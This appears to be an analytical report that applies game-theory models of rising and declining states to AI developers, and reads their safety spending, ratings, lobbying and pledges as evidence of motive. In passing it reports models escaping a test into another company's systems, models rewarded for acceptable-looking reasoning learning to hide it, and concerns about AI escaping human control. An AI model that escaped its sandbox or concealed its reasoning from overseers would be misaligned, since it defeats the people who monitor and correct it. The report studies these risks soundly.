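Suppose the rising state tries to calm its rival with a sunk cost of m, such as a large gift to an international fund. If the gift works, a security-seeking state ends up with −m, which is better than war as long as m is below 10. A greedy state will exploit its lead afterwards and end up with 100 − m, which is better than war as long as m is below 110. The greedy state would therefore pay much more to be believed.

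Any gift large enough to deter a greedy state would also deter a security-seeking one, whose limit is much lower, so sunk costs can't separate the two. A more destructive war doesn't help either. If war cost 60, the limit would be 160 for the greedy state and 60 for the security-seeking one, and the gap would still be 100, the value of the prize. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

A gift of 50 would even be a bad sign in this example, because only a greedy state could gain from making it. A rival that understood this would attack, so neither type would give 50. Both might give 5, but the rival would learn nothing from that gift and would have to rely on its earlier estimate. The rival should wait only if it thinks the chance that the rising state is greedy is at most 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a war.

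### Binding conduct without revealing a motive

Tying hands can still restrain both types of state. If breaking a promise of restraint carries a penalty of 100, a greedy state has nothing to gain by exploiting its lead. It will still make the promise, because keeping it yields 0 and a war yields −10. A security-seeking state will promise too, so the rival learns nothing about the other state's motive but can safely wait.

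This outcome requires V_D ≤ m, meaning the penalty must be at least as large as the prize. Smaller penalties could still help if greedy states differ in how much they value the prize, since a penalty of 60 would restrain those that value it at less than 60.

Making the penalty larger doesn't normally reveal the motive, because a greedy state can always promise and then keep its word. Patell and Guest find an exception when a greedy state would suffer a loss r by leaving its lead unused, perhaps because it fears that its rival will develop powerful AI and erase the lead. Let r be 15 and the penalty 115. If the greedy state promises and then exploits its lead, it gets 100 − 115, or −15. If it promises and holds back, it also gets −15. War gives it −10, so it refuses to promise, while a security-seeking state promises and keeps its word. In general, the two types separate if the penalty is at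 least V_D + c, here 110, and r is at least c, here 10.

This works only if the greedy state is more frightened than the security-seeking one. Patell and Guest think it may be, but fear is what makes a security-seeking developer race in the first place. If such a developer also expected to lose 15 by leaving its lead unused, it would refuse to promise too, and its rival would learn nothing from the refusal.

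If the penalty stops working, the rival faces a developer that is no longer restrained and whose motive is unknown. This becomes more likely as the developer's power grows. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Incentives that look substantial today may matter little once AI has made their target much richer and less dependent on others. A fine that would bankrupt an AI company now might later equal a week of its revenue. In the model, the penalty has to be worth 100 to the state that already has the lead, and observers have to guess in advance what that state will care about.

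A foreclosure guarantee would make the lead impossible to exploit, so no penalty would be needed. Patell and Guest give the example of AI systems that reliably refuse to help dominate another country, whoever asks. Such a guarantee would bind both types of state equally. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse so reliably, and rivals would need to confirm that no secret, unrestricted system existed. The guarantee would also have to cover every successor that the restricted systems helped to build.

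### Why Kydd's types separate

Kydd shows that the right stakes can separate greedy from security-seeking states, while Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs cannot. The results are compatible because Kydd's greedy state has something worth taking in the first round. In Patell and Guest's models, a greedy state has nothing to take until it has its lead, so it gives up nothing by behaving well before then.

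Suppose the greedy state could take something worth 50 now. An AI company, for instance, might have a model good enough at hacking to steal its competitors' research. Taking the 50 would reveal the state's motive and provoke the war, which would reduce its gain by 10, to 40. If it can get 100 by waiting, it will wait, and its restraint will look just like that of a state that never wanted to take anything. It would act now only if the immediate gain were more than 110.

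In Kydd's game, a developer that expects enormous power later has a very small α, because what it could take today is tiny compared with what it could take then. Observers can still learn from a developer's restraint, but they should give it more weight the more the developer could have gained by acting badly. A company that passed up a large and lasting advantage has given better evidence than one that passed up a small profit.

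### Time horizons

Whether a greedy state waits also depends on how heavily it discounts the future. Suppose the lead is five years away and each year of waiting reduces the value of the prize by a tenth. The prize is then worth about 59 today, more than the 40 from acting now, so the state waits. If each year reduces the value by a fifth, the prize is worth only about 33 today, so the state acts now and reveals that it is greedy.

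But if the lead is two years away, the less patient state values it at 64 and waits too. Greedy developers that expect to reach powerful AI soon therefore find it easier to keep up a pretence, and an observer who shares their forecast should be warier of their good behaviour.

Haynes models a state that is unsure of both the aims and the time horizon of its counterpart. He finds that shorter horizons can make signals more credible, because impatient states are less willing to accept short-term losses in order to pretend. Under other conditions, shorter horizons encourage hedging, which makes it harder for a peaceful state to reassure others. He also finds that uncertainty about both aims and horizons can allow cooperation in a wider range of cases than uncertainty about only one.

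Kaiser Wilhelm's change of policy in 1897 is an example of impatience revealing a motive. Britain was about to be occupied by the Boer War, so a patient Germany would have waited. Wilhelm had wanted the colonies and the fleet all along, but Haynes argues that the rise of the Social Democratic Party made him less patient, because he needed quick successes abroad to keep his supporters happy.

For an AI company, the equivalent might be investors who demand a profit this year, or a competitor that is about to overtake it. If a company under such pressure still passes up a chance to exploit others, its restraint is stronger evidence of its motive than the same restraint from a company with plenty of money and a founder whom no board can remove. Bad behaviour under pressure is harder to interpret, since a security-seeking company that is running out of money may cut corners too.

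### Motives that change

In all of these models, a state's motive stays the same. Patell and Guest use the term "type-shift problem" for the possibility that it changes. Even leaders who stay in office may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive lead would bring, so past conduct is a poor guide to how anyone would use it.

Suppose the rival is sure that the rising state is security-seeking now, but thinks it has a probability p of becoming greedy before it gains its lead. If the rival waits, it expects to lose p × V_B. War would cost it c, so it should wait only if

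p ≤ c / V_B

If the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being dominated, it could tolerate at most a 10% chance of domination. If the leadership had a 3% chance of turning greedy each year, the cumulative chance would exceed that limit in the fourth year. If the rival would lose 1,000 from being dominated, the limit would be only 1%.

Patell and Guest apply this limit to promises backed by a penalty, but the limit needs a further condition in that case. A penalty large enough to restrain a greedy state will also restrain a security-seeking state that turns greedy, unless the new leaders value the prize more highly than was assumed when the penalty was set. The limit applies in full to a rival that relies on the other state's good motive with no penalty. A state's motive can also improve if an aggressive leader loses office.

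### Relaxing the assumptions

Patell and Guest stress that their models describe an unusually hard case, and that a real rival would have several reasons for doubt. It might see a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive lead, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would exploit it. Together, these imply a 10% chance of domination, at which waiting is no worse than war. Even modest reassurance would then make waiting the better choice. With the two 50% doubts, the rival needs to be only 60% sure of American restraint, compared with 90% if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive lead.

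There are good reasons to doubt that the lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state might need to be several generations of AI ahead of its competitors. Competitors that could steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might never fall that far behind if they had the skill to use and improve them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If the rival expected to catch up in a few years, American restraint would have to last only until then, and motives would have less time to change.

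The same doubts do less to reduce the penalty needed to bind a greedy state, because the state decides whether to exploit its lead once it has one, when the doubts have gone. If the chance of winning a prize of 100 is 30%, a penalty of 30 might seem enough beforehand, but a greedy state that won would break its promise and gain 70 after the penalty. Uncertainty can also increase the danger of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win.

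The rival that Patell and Guest describe can only attack or do nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that it would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take such a risk again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Yoder observes that states have reason to reassure only those who could otherwise harm them. So if an attack became unthinkable and the rival had no other way to harm a greedy state, that state would no longer need to pretend to be security-seeking.

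Governments have options short of war, and competing companies have only such options. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment, which gives a rising state less reason to fake cooperation. Suppose containment will reduce the future prize from 100 to 30 however well the rising state behaves. A greedy state that could take 50 now and keep 40 of it no longer has a reason to wait, so it takes the 50 and reveals that it is greedy. A government that restricts another country's supply of AI chips whatever that country does would be using this kind of strategy. The drawback is that containment also hurts security-seeking states.

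In his 2026 article, Yoder suggests that a declining state could also learn a rising state's motives by withdrawing from a region, because a hostile rising state would then have less reason to hide its aims there. A government might similarly relax its supervision of an AI company in some minor matter and watch what the company does, though a patient company would probably recognize the test.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder model a rising state that chooses how far to challenge its rival, and a rival that can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. In their model, the option of limited responses prevents war and lets the rising state show its preferences credibly by holding back. But Schram (2020) finds that if the rising state doesn't know how well its rival can interfere with its growth, a greater ability to interfere can leave the rival worse off, because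 of how the rising state reacts. Governments that want to use limited measures to learn about an AI developer may therefore do better if the developer knows roughly what those governments can do.

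## Reading safety spending

AI companies often cite their safety spending as proof of good intentions. Sunk costs alone can't distinguish greedy developers from security-seeking ones, but some items in a safety budget would hurt a greedy developer more. An observer who wants to judge motive has to find those items, but outsiders see very little of any developer's budget.

### What outsiders can count

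Developers disclose little about the size of their safety teams, though staff ought to be the easiest thing to count. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published about twice a year, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety teams. Five of the nine graded companies returned the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts, and Google DeepMind gave none either. Outsiders have to guess from job adverts, lists of authors and public profiles.

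Computing power, or compute, is harder to see from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers one week at one company and leaves out the compute used to serve customers. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) noted. A low share may therefore understate the effort, since some safety work, such as having people read a model's answers closely, uses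 very little compute.

Anyone can count a company's research papers, but the company decides which findings to publish, and a count gives a trivial paper the same weight as a discovery. Outsiders can see grants when the donor announces them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. OpenAI's answer didn't include a separate figure for AI resilience, so readers can't tell from it how much will go to safety.

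Large sums also need to be compared with what the giver has. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A $1 billion gift would transform most academic fields but use less than 1% of that cash.

### What the safety ratings measure

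Raters try to combine all this into a grade. For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts judged the nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the part of the index that covers existential safety, which includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers, no company scored above a D+.

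The grades help show whether a company is careful, but a careful company may still be greedy. Law can also raise a grade. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. Those companies would therefore have done much of the same work whatever their motives.

A bad grade is ambiguous too. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. But a company whose leaders sincerely think superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to spend money on controlling it, however they would use a lead over their rivals.

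### How much of the budget pays for itself

Suppose a company announces that it spends $1 billion a year on safety. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The net cost is the spending minus whatever it earns or saves the company, not counting the value of being trusted.

| Spending | Cost | Net cost to a security-seeker | Net cost to a greedy developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse, and making models reliable | 650 | 0 | 0 |
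| Tests that laws or large customers require | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Research on controlling much stronger AI | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety tools and findings given to rivals | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Tests that hold up training or releases | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **150** | **290** |

The first $800 million pays for itself whether the developer is greedy or security-seeking, because customers pay for reliable models, filters prevent scandals, and the company couldn't sell its product without the required tests. Research on controlling stronger AI is a sacrifice in this example, since much of the benefit comes later and rivals may share it. But a greedy developer also needs AI that obeys it, so it benefits from the research as much as a security-seeking one does.

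The two types differ only over the last two rows, sharing tools and waiting for test results, which together cost $100 million. Both shrink a developer's lead, which a greedy developer planned to use. If being trusted is worth $200 million to each type, only the security-seeker will fund the whole budget. If it is worth $300 million, both will. An observer who sees only the announced total can't tell whether a developer funded every row, because a greedy developer could drop the last three, spend that $200 million on more filters, and still announce $1 billion.

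Even the last two rows would not help an observer tell the two apart if the security-seeking developer were so exposed to a rival that delay harmed it as much as a greedy one.

Some safety spending looks like a sacrifice even though the company had little choice. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers, and that the company says it won't bill customers for this. That is a lot of compute, but OpenAI introduced the system after its models had broken out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Any company in that position would spend heavily to avoid a second break-in.

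CSET counts investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can follow, as a reducible cost. But unlike a deposit in escrow, this investment benefits the developer whether it later behaves well or badly, because it understands its models better.

### Where the compute comes from

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety research has to come from one of the other two. New capabilities arrive later if it comes from capability research, but on the same dates if it comes from customers.

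Slowing its own capability research is better evidence of a developer's motive than serving fewer customers. Both types dislike losing revenue from customers, but losing some of a research lead matters most to a developer that wants to use that lead.

But the more informative choice, cutting capability research, isn't always much safer. In Gan's baseline case, going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and early safety research paid for by customers reduces the risk to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research reduced it by at most one more percentage point. A developer that cared only about preventing catastrophe could reasonably leave its capability research alone, so not cutting it isn't strong evidence of greed.

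Outsiders would need trustworthy figures to apply this test. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. In the paper's made-up example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to classifiers that catch misuse and 4% to other research, including safety.

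If companies were rewarded for doing safety research, they would have a reason to classify capability research as safety research. A team that teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully could honestly claim to be doing either. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, calls this kind of problem gamification: once people know that a measure earns them credit, it may stop tracking what it was meant to measure. In technical supplements to the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic logging would not hold up if companies tried to game it, and that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than the 4% that non-capability research gets in their example. Audits with that much error could catch a company secretly racing, but they couldn't reliably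 show whether its safety share had doubled.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. At the time, this was the most specific promise of safety spending by any large AI developer. A new team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work.

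Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That same month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), a Chinese commentary on safety promises, reports that OpenAI later disbanded two more safety teams, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment. Disbanding a team doesn't always end its work. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI still listed groups working on interpretability, oversight and control, and on detecting models that scheme against their users.

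OpenAI's promise was weak even before the company broke it. It covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of the 2026 total. OpenAI also named no auditor and no penalty, so a greedy developer could have made the same promise at no risk and used it to recruit safety researchers, who are scarce and want compute.

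OpenAI's failure to deliver the promised chips is somewhat better evidence than the promise, though a well-meaning company that ran short of chips might have failed too. Suppose a greedy developer would break such a promise 90% of the time and a security-seeking one 60%. An observer who was 40% confident that OpenAI was security-seeking should then lower that to about 31%. Anyone who had raised their trust a lot when OpenAI made the promise had to lower it more, and should have waited to see whether OpenAI delivered.

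### Spending that hurts the spender

Some safety work does set a greedy developer back more than a security-seeking one, and an observer can look for it directly. The clearest example is work that delays the developer's own progress. Larsen and Dean estimate that moving compute out of capability research from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. A company that did this alone would give its rivals much of that time to gain on it. Few greedy developers would accept that, but when trust is low, few security-seekers would either, so an observer is likely to see only smaller delays.

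Helping rivals is cheaper and more common. OpenAI has released its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and other developers can use them for free. This is mildly reassuring, because a developer that wanted to win whatever the consequences would rather its competitors wasted time writing their own tests. But such a developer would also enjoy the goodwill, and might like the industry to adopt its standards.

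Safety spending also includes looking for faults in one's own models and publishing them. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. Developers try to avoid this, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake themselves. OpenAI fixed it and found no clear evidence of harm, so it risked fairly little by disclosing it. A company that published a fault serious enough to lose it a major customer would give much stronger evidence of its motives.

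A company's claim that safety will cost money is more convincing when it is made to investors, because the money is theirs. Companies have an incentive to tell regulators that safety is expensive and to tell investors that it isn't. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, which most of them don't want to hear. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the rest of the filing, though he may be reading too much into a document that lawyers write to sound normal.

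### Political spending

Developers and their backers also spend money to support or oppose laws that would bind the whole industry. In the payoff tables at the start, a security-seeker likes mutual restraint best, so it should welcome a rule that reliably holds everyone back. A greedy developer that expects its rivals to hold back without a rule gets 2 by racing and only 1 under the rule, so defeating the rule is worth up to 1 to it. If it expects everyone to race without a rule, it also prefers the rule, because it gets 1 from mutual restraint and 0 from a general race. Spending money to block binding rules is therefore some evidence of greed, particularly in a developer that thinks it is winning.

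American political spending is easier to see than safety budgets, because super PACs (groups that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections) have to report their donors. The largest early effort against AI regulation was Leading the Future. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, it reported no new donations for the previous quarter. By then, groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

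These sums are uncertain evidence of a developer's motives. Brockman's money is his own, not OpenAI's, though his views as the company's president matter if he would help decide how to use a lead. An investment firm may oppose regulation because it owns shares in companies that would have to comply. A security-seeker could sincerely oppose a law that made American developers hold back while Chinese ones remained free to race. Even so, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments.

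Supporting regulation can also hurt a developer. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Anthropic's warning to investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic has suffered much yet. A leading company may also gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A donation would be the strongest evidence against greed if it supported a law that restricted the donor more than its rivals, and if the donor had enough of a lead to do well without the law.

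## Reading public promises and binding rules

OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute included no auditor and no penalty, so keeping it depended on the company's goodwill. Putting a developer's reputation at stake gives it more reason to keep a promise, but only if someone notices a breach and acts on it.

Suppose a greedy developer would gain 1 by breaking a promise and lose 3 if others punished it. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing the breach and a 50% chance of acting once they notice, the expected penalty is 0.75, so the developer will promise and then cheat. If both chances are 80%, the expected penalty is 1.92, so it will either keep its promise or refuse to make one. A developer that can rewrite its own promise can also change the wording before doing what it promised not to do. An observer therefore needs to know who can amend a promise as well as who would punish a breach.

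### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise of this kind is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It set out levels of safeguards, with stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

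Anthropic had two ways out of the promise. It could revise the policy at any time, and a clause in the second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's staff often described the policy as firmer than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him.

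Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk reliably low are in the second group, about which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its safety roadmap consists of public goals that it will grade itself on, which it distinguishes from "hard commitments".

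Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day. The company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. US policy had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. The higher levels might also need protection that no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME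 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also added a requirement that it publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers must now see a nearly complete copy if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In October it set a goal of having a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That goal at least has a date, so anyone can check whether Anthropic meets it.

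### What the change reveals

Critics disagree about what Anthropic did wrong. Mowshowitz thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, though he thanks it for admitting this in advance. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still answer for having made the promise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the industry, describes the company in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

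Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if others didn't adopt similar commitments. He grants that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding than that.

The change is weaker evidence about motive than either side suggests. In the payoff tables at the start, both types prefer to race when their rival races. A security-seeking company that no longer expected its rivals to hold back would therefore want to get out of a promise to stop alone, just as a greedy company would. The change mostly shows what Anthropic had come to believe about its competitors.

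The timing is also consistent with either motive. Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. An honest company would warn people early like this, but a greedy one would also rather amend a promise than break it, because people punish amendments less. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about 0%.

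An observer should worry more that the promise brought Anthropic benefits early, while its burdens would have come late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Habryka says the policy also made it socially acceptable for senior staff to work there. A greedy developer would readily make a promise on those terms. Anthropic did bear some burden when it built new filters against chemical and biological weapons and deployed them in May 2025 to comply with its own rules. But by its own account the cost was reasonable, so this was a mild test of its commitment.

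Mowshowitz sees a pattern, since many people, himself included, once understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and makes a significant sacrifice to do so.

### What it cost Anthropic

A promise deters cheating only if breaking it hurts, so other developers had reason to watch what happened to Anthropic next.

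Investors don't seem to have minded. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This is also indirect evidence that Anthropic wasn't losing many customers over its safety policy, since such losses would have made that price hard to get. Some staff objected to the company's direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September, and Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His complaint was about the race in general, and one resignation doesn't show that staff were leaving in large numbers.

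The company's standing suffered most, particularly among former supporters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from an AI safety community that Anthropic used to count as its closest ally. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. They say it has used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

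More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers named the February change to the RSP as one of their main charges.

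The statement comes close to calling Anthropic greedy in this report's sense, since it ends by rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". But a frightened company would also do what the statement lists, racing and weakening a unilateral pledge. The statement's word "quietly" is also unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. Some signers build AI themselves and might benefit if a competitor lost its reputation. Others are harder to dismiss, such as the chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, who signed four months after their institute gave Anthropic the highest safety grade of any company. The two judgements are compatible, because the grade mostly measures how careful the company is, while the statement is about what it wants.

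So the penalty was real, but it was mostly criticism and didn't stop a record listing. A greedy developer would conclude that it could do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which loosened commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company more reason to loosen its commitments.

### Promises that companies made together

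AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what models can do. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

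*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric for each of the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose, but a company doesn't risk its reputation on a promise that outsiders can't check.

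At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, out of 20 that had signed. The count doesn't show whether the companies followed their frameworks. Anthropic also signed, but version 3 of its policy allows it to go ahead partly because others would anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise.

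Companies have also reversed rules they made for themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, but that between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually reversed those bans and sought defence partnerships. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An observer learns little about any one company when every competitor drops the same rule at about the same time.

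No government ever enforced the 2023 commitments, and the White House page recording them is now archived. The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding". The six companies have very different records, so we can't tell them apart by their signatures, but we may be able to if some let the evaluators in and others don't.

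### Conditional promises

Some promises are harder to escape than a policy that a company wrote for itself.

| Kind of promise | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| A company's own policy | Its board |
| "We stop if others do" | The company, if it judges whether the condition holds, or any rival that refuses to stop |
| A charter or trust | Usually the shareholders, if enough of them agree |
| A contract with penalties | The parties together, or one of them by paying |
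| An executive order | The next president, or the same one |
| A statute | The legislature |

A conditional promise addresses the security-seeker's main fear, which is holding back alone. Version 3 of the RSP contains two important ones. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building highly capable AI, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can.

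These are the right cases to make promises about, because greedy and security-seeking developers want different things only when the rival holds back. A commitment to slow down while ahead would require a greedy developer to give up the lead it was racing for. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is clear enough, and the promises might never apply if a competitor is close behind.

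A greedy developer loses little by making a promise it will probably never have to keep. If keeping the promise would lose it 1 unit, and it sees a 5% chance that its rivals will meet the condition, its expected loss is only 0.05. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report that, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, offered a pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably paused too. The offer would be better evidence that Anthropic seeks security if the company also spent money on ways to verify a pause, because the condition would then be more likely to be met. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely is weaker evidence, since outsiders can't check what he believes.

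Even a reliable conditional agreement might not distinguish greedy developers from security-seeking ones, because a greedy developer will also sign if it expects a general race otherwise, just as it would accept a binding rule.

### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to promise to work safely. Two teams compete over about 100 rounds for a large prize. A team that works safely pays a small cost each round. One that cuts corners moves s times as fast but runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

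Two careful teams split the prize. Two careless ones finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so the pair is better off careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1. A careless team racing a careful one gets the whole prize, however, and in the model teams tend to copy whoever is doing well. The result is a range of risks in which teams would do better being careful but mostly end up careless:

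1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

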